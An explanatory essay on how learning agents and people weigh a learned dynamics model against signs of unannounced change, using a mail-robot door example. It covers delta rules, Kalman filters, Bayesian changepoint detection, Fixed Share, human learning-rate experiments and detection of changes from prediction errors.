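# When an Agent Should Trust Its Own Model of a World That May Have Changed

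## What a dynamics model is and how the world can change unnoticed

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays a video game. Many agents learn from experience a rule for predicting what will happen next, given the current situation and the action they take, and they pick the action with the best predicted results. This rule is the agent's dynamics model. The world can change after the agent has learned its model, sometimes without any visible sign, and the agent then has to decide how much to keep relying on the model. Statisticians, control engineers and machine learning researchers have all worked on parts of this problem.

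### Planning with a learned model

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning from the results of their actions. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

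Suppose a robot carries mail from a mail room to an office, either through a door or down a long corridor. The door sometimes sticks, and when it does it stays shut for the rest of that trip. The robot has tried the door on 1,000 trips, and the door has opened on 900 of them, so the robot's dynamics model gives the door a 0.9 chance of opening. A trip takes 20 seconds through the door and 40 by the corridor. If the door is stuck, the robot spends 30 seconds going there and back before it sets off down the corridor. The reward for a trip is minus the number of seconds it takes.

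Planning means using the model to work out a policy before acting. The standard calculation gives each action in each state a value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, R is the reward for the transition, the maximum is over the actions a′ available afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, trying the door has a value of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−30 − 40) = −25 and taking the corridor has a value of −40, so the robot tries the door. The two routes are equally good when the door's chance of opening is 0.6. At 0.5, trying the door would take 45 seconds on average, so the corridor would be better.

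An agent can also do without a dynamics model. A model-free method learns the values directly by averaging how past trips turned out, and keeps no record of what each action does. A model-free mail robot would hold two numbers, −25 and −40. If a caretaker reported that the door now opens half the time, neither number would change, and the robot would lose time on many trips before its average reflected the change. A robot with a dynamics model can replace 0.9 with 0.5 and plan again at once. In *Lightweight Adaptation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey (2011) favours models on similar grounds, because an agent that stores the effects of its actions can notice when one changes and has useful information for adapting.

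That advantage is hard to obtain in practice. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained agents on a grid with two exits, one worth 4 points and the other 2. They then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agents gather new experience only in a small zone around it. An agent that makes full use of a model should now head for the other exit from nearly everywhere else on the grid. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, kept heading for the first. Of three simple model-based methods that had learned the original task about equally well, only one found the new best policy. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems whose dynamics models are neural networks, also adapted poorly in a version of the test with a simulated arm. An agent therefore needs both a model and a planning procedure that accounts for the change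 in every state it affects.

Researchers call a neural-network dynamics model a world model. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Dreamer family of agents, which includes DreamerV2, uses one. The agent acts and stores its experience in a replay buffer. It trains the world model on sequences drawn at random from that buffer, then trains its policy on imagined sequences from the world model. Errors in the world model therefore carry over into the policy, and a poor policy gathers poor data for the next round. In one experiment, a Dreamer agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. It took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start, even though the ball had been in view for tens of thousands of steps. Kauvar and colleagues attribute much of the problem to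 the random sampling, which uses training time on old experience and leaves less for the new.

### The assumption of a stationary world

A world is stationary if the same probabilities govern it at all times. For the mail robot, this would mean that the door is as likely to open tomorrow as it was on the first trip or the thousandth. Most learning methods assume the world is stationary, and with good reason, since old data is then as useful as new. If all 1,000 tries count equally, the standard error of the robot's estimate is about 0.01. If the robot used only its last 20 tries, the error would be about 0.07, too large to tell 0.9 from 0.8 with any confidence.

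Torrey notes that the theorems guaranteeing success for some basic algorithms also assume a stationary environment, though in practice agents often cope with changes that are rare enough or slow enough. Some methods cannot cope with any change. Wan and colleagues point to methods that gradually reduce exploration or the learning rate, which is the share of each new prediction error by which an estimate moves. This is sensible in a stationary world, but if the world changes late, the agent has almost stopped learning by then.

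Whether a world counts as stationary depends partly on what the state includes. If the robot could measure the wear on the hinge, a fixed law might give the door's chance of opening for each degree of wear. Because the robot sees only the door, that chance can change without any change in the state it observes. Kauvar and colleagues formalize this by making the transition probabilities, rewards and observations all depend on a hidden variable, χ, which marks the phase the world is in. The value of χ switches at the changepoint, and the agent gets no explicit cue that this has happened. An agent that allows for χ faces a hard but ordinary inference problem. But if an agent's hypotheses include only doors with a fixed chance of opening, they exclude the true world, and its learning problem is not realizable in the technical sense.

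Besides shifts in transition probabilities, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists shifts in the agent's starting state, the reward, the observations, and the way the agent's policy is implemented. In its test grid, a shift in dynamics makes obstacles that used to stand still move one cell per step, while a shift in observation displaces the agent's view by one cell without moving anything in the grid. A stiff hinge or a misaligned camera might cause the mail robot to fail repeatedly at its door, but only the stiff hinge would make 0.9 the wrong probability for the door.

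AI safety researchers took up the subject in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. A distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. The paper gave the example of a cleaning robot that brings the harsh materials it found useful on factory floors into an office, and warned that such a system may do badly while wrongly assuming that it does well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small test in which an agent learns to get past a lake of lava by a bridge, then must do so again with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, less one for each step. After a million training steps, two then-recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5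 in the changed world, where agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) later matched particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the lava task in text form to four language models released in 2025. With no training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the best of the four, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −6.5, against a maximum of about 40. Smaller models learned the task well after reinforcement learning on it. The untrained models are unlikely to have scored poorly because they were relying on an outdated map, since they had not practised on the original layout. In the failure that Çağatan and Zhao examine, GPT-5-mini misjudged whether it stood in line with the gap.

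### Three ways for a change to be quiet

In the lava world, the agent can at least see where the bridge is now. A quiet change is a change in how the world behaves that happens without any signal to the agent. The mail robot's door can change quietly in three ways.

A single observation may show little of the change. Suppose the hinge bends overnight and the door's chance of opening falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The next morning the door sticks, but in 1,000 earlier tries the robot has already met a stuck door 100 times, and it should have met about ten cases of two failures in a row. The door also still opens half the time. The old model allows all of these outcomes. Only their frequencies have changed, and the robot needs many tries to detect that. A worse fault would be easier to notice. If someone bricked up the doorway, the robot would soon have ten failures in a row, which has a chance of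 one in ten billion under the old model.

A change can also be gradual. Suppose rust lowers the chance of opening by 0.001 with each trip, so that it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over 400 trips. There is no single changepoint to find. If the robot compares its latest 50 trips with the 50 before them, it should expect 2.5 fewer openings, but two such batches typically differ by three or more through luck alone, so each comparison looks normal. Yet after about 300 trips the chance falls below 0.6, and from then on the robot is taking the wrong route.

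The change can also happen where the agent no longer looks. Suppose the robot has learned about the bad hinge and switched to the corridor, and a caretaker then repairs the door. The door's chance of opening returns to 0.9, but the robot's model still has it at 0.5, so the robot keeps taking the corridor and loses 15 seconds on every trip from then on. Better statistics would not help, because trips down the corridor yield no data about the door. Maze experiments in 1990 produced the same failure in a planning agent, which never took a shortcut that had opened after it learned the maze.

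### Two opposite errors

When the world may have changed unnoticed, an agent can err by keeping a stale model, one that was correct when the agent learned it but no longer is, or by abandoning a good model because of a run of bad luck or a false report. In the door example, if the chance has fallen to 0.5 and the robot keeps trying the door, it loses 5 seconds a trip compared with taking the corridor. If the chance has fallen to 0.1, it loses 25 seconds. If the door still works but the robot stops using it because somebody reported the wrong door as broken, it loses 15 seconds.

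The errors also differ in how long they are likely to last. A robot that keeps trying a bad door observes it on every trip, and the failures eventually become hard to dismiss, whereas a robot that has given up on a good door stops observing it and may never discover its mistake. This is a reason to be slow to abandon an old model, at least where a failed prediction wastes only seconds. Where one failure could wreck the robot, it may not survive long enough to collect the evidence.

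An agent can also have trouble halfway between the two. Torrey trained a simulated courier to deliver packages between rooms, then cut the reward for each delivery from 10 to 5. The best routes stayed the same. But after its first delivery at the lower reward, the courier lowered its estimate of the route it had just used, so other routes, which still had their old values, looked better. It had to correct those values one by one, and a courier that started with no knowledge learned the new task faster.

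One remedy Torrey tried was to keep the old knowledge and stop trusting it only after it had failed often enough to rule out chance. A failure meant a wrong prediction of both the next state and the reward, and in the courier's world, where actions seldom misfire, two failures were enough. The courier had an easier task than the mail robot because the procedure takes it as given that the world has changed. For a door that sticks one time in ten, two failures are weak evidence of a change. Even if the rule required two failures in a row, an unchanged door would trigger it once every 110 trips on average. Requiring five in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 111,000 trips. But if the chance of opening had fallen to 0.5, the robot would keep using the door for another 62 trips on average before five failures in a row occurred.

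## Weighing old evidence against a new observation

Torrey's procedure drops an old estimate all at once, but most learning methods adjust it gradually, after every observation. How well they handle an unannounced change depends on the size of that adjustment.

### Running averages and constant learning rates

Many of these methods use the same formula, the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate)

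The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. For the mail robot, an observation is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it sticks. If the robot's current estimate is 0.9, a stuck door gives a prediction error of −0.9 and an open one gives +0.1.

A learner that assumes a stationary world sets α to 1/n at the nth observation, so its estimate is the average of everything it has seen. In *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, a dissertation on how people learn in changing environments, Nassar (2012) explains that this is the best strategy for a noisy but stable quantity, and that the learning rate decays to zero. After 1,000 tries, the robot's learning rate is about 0.001, and one more failure moves its estimate only from 0.9 to 0.8991.

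If the door's chance of opening now falls to 0.5, the running average after n more tries will be about (900 + 0.5n) / (1,000 + n). The average takes 1,000 tries to fall to 0.7 and 3,000 to fall to 0.6, the break-even point between the door and the corridor. At 5 seconds lost per trip, the robot will have wasted more than four hours by then.

A constant learning rate adapts much faster. With α = 0.02, the weight of each observation shrinks by 2% every time a new one arrives. The estimate after n tries is about 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 0.7 in 35 tries and to 0.6 in 69. But the estimate never settles. In a stable world, its standard deviation is √(α / (2 − α) × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.03, compared with 0.0095 for the running average of 1,000 tries. However long the robot works, its estimate is only as precise as an average of 99 tries. A learning rate of 0.1 would bring the estimate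 down to 0.6 in 14 tries, but four failures in a row would then be enough to send the robot down the corridor even if the door had not changed.

The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, shows what a choice of learning rate assumes about the world. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, describe it with three variances. The observation noise, s, is the scatter of single observations around the true value. The process noise, v, is the variance of the random step that the true value takes between observations. The third, w, is the filter's current uncertainty about the true value. The learning rate, which engineers call the gain, is

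α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

and after each observation the uncertainty becomes (1 − α)(w + v).

Without process noise, w shrinks towards zero and the gain falls as 1/n, as in the running average. With process noise, some uncertainty returns before every observation, and the gain stops falling when each observation removes exactly as much uncertainty as the noise adds. This happens when α² / (1 − α) = v / s. For the door, s is about 0.09, the variance of a single outcome. A gain of 0.02 is right if v is about 0.000037, meaning that the chance of opening drifts by about 0.006 from one trip to the next. If the drift were twice as large, the best gain would be about 0.04. These figures are approximate because the filter assumes bell-shaped noise and a door has only two outcomes.

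As long as v and s are fixed, the gain does not depend on what the robot observes. It stays at 0.02 even after ten failures in a row. That suits a hinge that rusts a little every day. But if the hinge bends overnight, the robot would do better to learn quickly for a while and then slow down, so its learning rate should depend on its observations.

### The weight on a fresh start

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, derive such a rule for sudden changes. In their model, a changepoint occurs at each time step with probability h, the hazard rate. At a changepoint, a quantity such as the door's chance of opening takes a new value drawn from the agent's initial prior, which is its belief before seeing any data. Otherwise, the old value stays.

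Before the next trip, the robot's belief about the door should therefore be a mixture, with weight 1 − h on its current belief and weight h on its initial prior. Bayes' rule then multiplies each part by the probability that it gave to what happened. Write P₀ for the probability of the observation under the initial prior and P₁ for its probability under the current belief. The weight on a fresh start becomes

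hP₀ / (hP₀ + (1 − h)P₁) = mS / (1 + mS)

where m = h / (1 − h) and S = P₀ / P₁. Liakoni and colleagues call S the Bayes factor surprise. The agent's new belief has two parts. One is the old belief, updated on the observation in the usual way, and the other is the initial prior, updated on this one observation as if nothing had come before it. The formula gives the weight of the second part. It is exact for worlds that change in the way the model assumes.

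Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 and the initial prior is uniform, so every chance of opening from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of a failure is 0.5 under the prior and 0.1 under the robot's current belief. So S is 5, and the weight on a fresh start is about 5%. The robot's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.87, as if its learning rate had been 0.03. For a success, S is only 0.56, and the weight on a fresh start is 0.6%.

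A run of failures has a much larger effect. Under the uniform prior, the probability of k failures in a row is 1 / (k + 1), because one failure makes the next more likely. Under the current belief, it is 0.1^k. For four failures, S is 0.2 / 0.0001, or 2,000. The table shows how the weight on a fresh start grows if we count only a change that came just before the run.

| Failures in a row | S | Weight if h = 0.01 | Weight if h = 0.001 |
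|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 33 | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 250 | 72% | 20% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 16,667 | 99% | 94% |

The Bayes factor surprise differs from Shannon surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to an observation. Suppose the robot timed its trips to the thousandth of a second. Any exact time would be very improbable and so have a high Shannon surprise. But it would usually be about as improbable under the initial prior, so S would be close to 1 and the robot would have no reason to start afresh. An improbable observation counts against the old belief only if a fresh start predicts it better. The formula also assumes that the observation is accurate, so a faulty door sensor would have the same effect as a broken door.

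### Following every possible changepoint

The robot's belief has two parts after one update and three after the next, because the last change may have come before the first observation, before the second, or not at all. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an orderly way to track these parts. One of its motivating examples is a robot navigating by old sensor data when a door may since have closed. Fearnhead and Liu independently developed the same kind of calculation, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

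The method works with the run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. The agent stores a probability for every possible run length, together with a summary of the data in that run. For the door, the summary is a count of openings and a count of failures. Each new observation leads to the following steps:

1. For each run length, calculate the probability of the observation from that run's counts alone.
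2. Growth: multiply the run length's probability by the result and by 1 − h, and make the run one observation longer.
3. Reset: multiply the same products by h instead, add them all up, and assign the total to run length 0.
4. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Add the observation to the counts of every continuing run, and give run length 0 the counts of the initial prior.

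The forecast for the next trip is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the robot is sure that nothing changed during its first 1,000 tries, and the hazard rate is 0.01. Before the next trip, run length 1,000 has a probability of 0.99 and run length 0 has a probability of 0.01. If the door then sticks, the robot multiplies each of these by the probability of sticking under that run length. This gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the old run and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for a new one, so the probability of a new run is 0.005 / 0.104, or 4.8%, the same weight that the surprise formula gave. After growth and reset, run length 1,001 has a probability of 94.2%, run length 1 has 4.8% and run length 0 has 1%.

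If the door changed just before the first failure, the probability of a second failure is two thirds. When the door sticks again, the total probability of a recent change rises to 28%. A third failure raises it to 75% and a fourth to 96%. Of that 96%, 82 percentage points are for a change just before the first failure and 14 are for a change during the run of failures. The robot then estimates a 0.21 probability that the door will open on its next trip. A constant learning rate of 0.02 would give 0.83, and a running average would give 0.896.

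With a constant hazard rate h, the method always assigns probability h to run length 0, whatever the agent has just observed, because a new run with no data yet has no predictions to test. Evidence of a change appears over the next few observations, as probability shifts toward short run lengths.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of daily returns of the Dow Jones share index, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the drilling data, the most probable run length dropped where the average reading jumped. These were demonstrations, and Adams and MacKay did not compare the method with others.

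The list of run lengths grows with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. Liakoni and colleagues developed three approximations whose computational demands do not grow with time. In their simulations, these estimated the hidden values about as well as algorithms that require more computation. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (2013) uses even less computation by combining a few delta rules, each with its own constant learning rate. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues later fixed errors in that paper (*Correction*, 2018), one of which had affected some of its results.

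Both the run-length method and the surprise formula assume that the value after a change is unrelated to the value before it. This is often too pessimistic. A caretaker who mends a hinge usually restores the door to roughly its old condition, but a robot that restarts from a uniform prior has to relearn 0.9.

### The price of a hedge

The Bayesian weight is right only if the world changes in the way the agent assumes. Other researchers look for guarantees that hold without any such assumption. Their best-known algorithm is Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995. It combines the forecasts of several "experts", which can be any forecasting rules. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the standard for the algorithm, which is how well someone could do by dividing all the data into segments in hindsight and picking the best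 expert for each. Fixed Share has to do nearly as well without knowing where the segments begin or which experts to pick.

Suppose the mail robot has two experts, one that always gives the door a 0.9 chance of opening and one that always gives it 0.5. The robot's forecast is their weighted average. After each trip, the robot multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then moves a small fixed share of each expert's weight, called the switching rate, to the other expert. If the switching rate is 0, this is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out.

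The last step lets the agent adapt much faster after a change. Without it, 1,000 trips through a door that opens nine times in ten would shrink the 0.5 expert's weight to about e⁻³⁶⁸. If the door's chance of opening then fell to 0.5, this expert would need about 720 trips to catch up. With a switching rate of 0.001, its weight never starts a trip below 0.001, so it needs only about 14 trips.

The loss from this protection is usually measured in nats. A forecaster that gave probability p to what happened loses −ln p nats (ln is the natural logarithm). A forecast of 0.9 that the door will open loses 0.1 nats if it opens and 2.3 nats if it sticks. Losses add up over time, and a forecaster that loses one nat more in total than a rival gave the whole sequence of outcomes about 37% of the probability the rival gave it. If nothing changes for 1,000 steps, a switching rate of 0.001 adds at most 1,000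 × −ln 0.999, or about 1 nat, to the total loss. If the door does change, moving to the other expert adds about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A forecaster that stayed at 0.9 when the true chance was 0.5 would lose an extra 0.51 nats per trip on average, so switching would make up for the 6.9 nats in about 14 trips.

Fixed Share resembles the run-length method, with the switching rate in place of the hazard rate. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes Fixed Share as weighting every possible schedule of experts, with a special prior over schedules. But the bound on Fixed Share's losses holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that no hazard rate describes.

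Hedging between actions can do far more harm than hedging between forecasts. A forecaster can average two experts' predictions, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and still have a usable forecast. A robot has to choose one route, because a path halfway between passing a pillar on the left and passing it on the right runs into the pillar. A forecaster also learns the outcome whatever it predicted, whereas a robot in the corridor learns nothing about the door. A small forecasting loss, measured in nats, can still mean a long delay or major repairs. If the robot's estimate moves from 0.61 to 0.59, its forecasts hardly change but its route does. And a robot that hedges by taking a dangerous staircase once in 1,000 trips may be destroyed on that trip.

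An agent may also incur a loss each time it changes its action. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) extends the analysis of Fixed Share to this case, with a loss of D for each switch. Regret is the loss in excess of the best single action in hindsight. Over τ rounds with N actions, the bound on regret is √(16Dτ log(Nτ)), so quadrupling D doubles the bound. If D is high enough for the number of rounds, the algorithm never changes its action. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, this happens once D is about eight times the largest possible loss in a round.

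### How people set the weight

Psychologists have tested whether people adjust their learning rates as these calculations imply they should. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the probabilities switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

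Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. Their average rates in both phases were within one standard error of those of a Bayesian learner that estimated from the outcomes how changeable the task was. According to the supplement by Behrens and colleagues, this learner correctly predicted 87% of people's choices, although it had no learning rate for the researchers to tune. It did slightly better than a delta rule with one learning rate fitted to each person, which predicted 85%, and one with a separate rate for each phase, which predicted 86%.

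The effect of volatility may also depend on the method of analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) estimated a learning rate for every trial in this kind of task and found no significant difference between the stable and volatile phases. It suggests that the phases' unequal lengths may partly explain this result.

A task that Nassar and colleagues used in 2010 lets researchers measure the learning rate more directly. People predict a number, see the actual number, and predict again. The numbers scatter around an average that occasionally jumps. A person's learning rate on each trial is the distance they move their prediction divided by the prediction error. Piray and Daw report that people in these studies learned faster after jumps and more slowly when the numbers were noisier.

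*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a formula for what an approximately ideal learner would do in this task:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and τ measures how uncertain the learner still is about the current average. The formula for Ω is the weight on a fresh start, mS / (1 + mS), applied to a number between 0 and 300. If the hazard rate is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a prediction error of 20 gives a 6% probability of a jump, and an error of 40 gives 97%. If the standard deviation is 20, an error of 40 gives only 12%.

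McGuire, Nassar and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally dissociable influences on learning rate in a dynamic environment*, turned the task into a game for 32 people. Players moved a bucket to catch bags of money dropping from a hidden helicopter. The helicopter usually stayed in place but sometimes moved, and the bags scattered widely in some runs and narrowly in others. The researchers measured how strongly each player's learning rate followed the two terms in the formula. An ideal player would score about 1 on both, but the median was 0.53 for the probability of a jump and 0.32 for uncertainty. Players also had a constant tendency to move 39% of the way towards the latest bag, and they learned slightly more from bags that carried a reward, though the reward had nothing to do with the helicopter's position. People therefore behaved like a mixture of the ideal learner and one with a constant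 learning rate, and they differed widely from one another.

The jump in learning rate after a change is a robust finding. *Consistency within change* (2024) found it in 219 people on two occasions. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024) is closer to the robot's problem, because its 96 participants estimated a changing probability as well as a changing quantity. Their estimates correlated with the ideal ones at 0.96 for quantities and 0.80 for probabilities. The lower correlation for probabilities is unsurprising, since a single yes-or-no outcome carries much less information than a number.

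### Noise and change call for opposite adjustments

When the world becomes harder to predict, whether an agent should learn faster or more slowly depends on the cause. The agent should give recent observations more weight if process noise has increased, because the true value is changing more, but less weight if observation noise has increased, because each observation is less reliable. Piray and Daw argue that many earlier studies varied only one of the two, and that both experimenters and learners can easily mistake one for the other.

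Their simulations use process-noise variances of 0.5 and 1.5 and observation-noise variances of 1 and 3. With the lower value of each, a Kalman filter that knew both variances would settle at a gain of 0.5. Raising only the process noise would increase the gain to 0.69, and raising only the observation noise would reduce it to 0.33. Raising both would leave the gain at 0.5, even though the observations would be much more variable.

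A learner can tell a constant chance from a changing one by the order of the observations. Suppose a robot uses two doors for several years, and each opens on half of its trips. One has a constant 0.5 chance of opening, while the other's chance switches between 0.9 and 0.1, staying at each for months at a time. The first door's outcomes are uncorrelated from trip to trip, so once the robot knows the chance is 0.5, it should ignore the latest result. The second door's outcomes come in streaks, with a correlation of about 0.64 between consecutive trips, so the robot should follow recent results closely. The overall success rate doesn't help the robot choose a learning rate, because it is the same for both doors.

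Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both observation noise and process noise, then disabled each estimate in turn. Without the estimate of observation noise, the model treated all unpredictability as change, so it learned faster as observations became less reliable. Without the estimate of process noise, it treated all unpredictability as observation noise, so it learned more slowly as the world changed faster.

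The evidence for the model comes from experiments that had already been published. Animals that have received a reward every time stop responding soon after the rewards end, while animals that were rewarded only half the time persist for longer. This makes sense if the second group has learned that the rewards are noisy. But a sudden departure from a stable pattern suggests real change. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a tone, and then experienced a few tones without one, learned faster when the shock became stronger. The most telling evidence comes from rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning. A shift in the pattern of events made healthy rats learn faster but made the damaged rats learn more slowly. The model predicts this reversal if the damage prevents the animal from attributing surprises to change.

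*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026) tested the full design on people. Participants caught bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird, in four blocks that combined low and high process noise with low and high observation noise. Varying both kinds of noise, rather than just one, makes it possible to tell whether a person with a high learning rate expects too much change or allows for too little observation noise.

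### Where the hazard rate comes from

The weight on a fresh start depends heavily on the hazard rate, as the table of failures above shows. After four failures in a row, the weight is 95% with a hazard rate of 0.01 and 67% with 0.001. Adams and MacKay chose their hazard rates in advance, using 1 in 250 for the drilling and share data and 1 in 1,000 for the mining data.

An agent can try to learn the rate of change instead. The Bayesian learner of Behrens and colleagues estimated the chance of reward, how fast that chance was changing, and how much to trust that speed to stay constant. *A delta-rule approximation to Bayesian inference in change-point problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) described a hierarchical model for worlds in which the frequency of changepoints is unknown. For worlds that drift, *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) added a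 second error-correcting rule to the Kalman filter to adjust the filter's estimate of the process noise.

These methods learn from changes, and a single door may provide very few. If the mail robot's door really stayed the same for 1,000 trips, a hazard rate of 0.01 is hard to believe, since it would produce such a long stable period only about once in 23,000 cases. A rate of 0.003 would do so 5% of the time, and any lower rate fits the record better. The robot has good reason to reject the left-hand column of weights in the table, but it cannot determine from its own records whether to expect a change every 1,000 trips or every 100,000. Records from other doors would help. If 50 similar doors had changed 20 times in a total of 50,000 trips, a hazard rate of 0.0004 would be a reasonable starting point.

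*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that Fixed Share achieves its best results only if someone can guess the best switching rate before seeing the data, but a wrong guess does not always make forecasts much worse. With two experts and one real change in 1,000 trips, a switching rate of 0.001 adds about 7.9 nats of loss in total. A rate ten times too high adds 14.6, because the forecaster hedges against a change on every trip. A rate ten times too low adds 9.3, and the robot needs about 18 trips instead of 14 to move to the better expert. By this measure it is safer to guess too low, though four more trips could matter a lot if each failure were dangerous.

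People seem to bring their own expectations about change to a new task. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* (2026) fitted a model with an explicit switching probability to people's choices in a reward-learning task and linked early stress to a greater expectation of change. That expectation may suit the environment where a person learned it but be wrong for the new task.

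The hazard rate may also vary with time. A constant rate implies that a door which has worked for ten years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than one installed yesterday. The method of Adams and MacKay allows the hazard rate to depend on the run length, so a designer who knows that hinges wear out can let it rise with age. A long record of success then makes the robot's estimate of 0.9 more precise, but also raises the chance that the estimate will soon be wrong. A designer who has no basis for any hazard rate can instead decide how many false alarms to tolerate and set the alarm threshold to match.

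## Detecting a change from prediction errors

An alarm that monitors a learned model's own uncertainty can miss a change with no obvious signs. That uncertainty mainly reflects how much data the model had on similar situations, and such a change doesn't alter those data.

### Why a model's own uncertainty is a poor alarm

Researchers usually estimate a neural network's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different random samples of the data. The networks make nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions spread out where data are scarce because each network generalizes differently. The size of this spread is called the ensemble disagreement.

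Suppose the mail robot had five models of its door, each fitted to a random sample of its 1,000 tries. Their estimates of the chance of opening would all be within a percentage point or two of 0.9. After the hinge bends, the estimates would all be wrong but still close together. Even twenty failures in a row would not change the models' disagreement unless the robot retrained them, because the measure of disagreement uses only their predictions, not the outcomes.

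*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports this failure in world models that predict a scene with a moving block. The researchers set the alarm to go off in 5% of runs in which nothing changed. It went off in only 2% of runs when they made the floor slippery partway through, and in 3% after a shove. Disagreement fell when they altered the scene's physics, although it rose when they altered its appearance.

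Disagreement does carry some information about errors in familiar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and the size of a world model's errors when the actions came from a policy for the task. The correlation was 0.03 when the actions were random, which took the model away from its training data.

A better detector compares predictions with outcomes. Haider and colleagues proposed one such detector, PEDM, in 2023. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), PEDM uses several networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state from the current state and action. It draws samples from every network's distribution and measures the distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. The score is high only if none of the samples is close to the actual next state.

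Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher reading on a faulty run than at the same moment of a normal run. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. PEDM averaged 0.87 and ensemble disagreement 0.72. PEDM was also the best of the eight when the fault was in the dynamics. It scored 0.93 when the lander's movements suddenly became much larger than normal, but only 0.61 when they became slightly larger and 0.64 when they changed only while the main engine was firing.

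*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) later compared fifteen detectors in six simulated worlds and found a narrower gap. Disagreement scored 0.86, the prediction error of a single network 0.91, and PEDM 0.92. These scores are averages over four faults, three of which corrupted the recorded observations and left the dynamics unchanged. Corrupted readings can look unfamiliar enough to make networks disagree, so these faults were probably easier to detect through disagreement than a subtle change would be.

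The best detector scored 0.96. It compared how well one network predicted each step forwards with how well another predicted it backwards. A version that used only the forward network did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it because it is simpler. Averaging the scores over the last 20 steps improved detection much more than adding the backward network did.

### The CUSUM test

Averaging helps because a single prediction error is weak evidence, so a good detector has to combine many. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the standard method to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control charts treated each measurement separately, which made them slow to reveal small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed carrying the evidence forward in a cumulative sum, a method that became known as CUSUM.

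The test compares the old probabilities with a particular set of new ones. After each observation x, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x)), which is positive if the new probabilities predicted x better. It adds this to a running sum W, and resets W to zero whenever the total would be negative:

W = max(0, previous W + ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x)))

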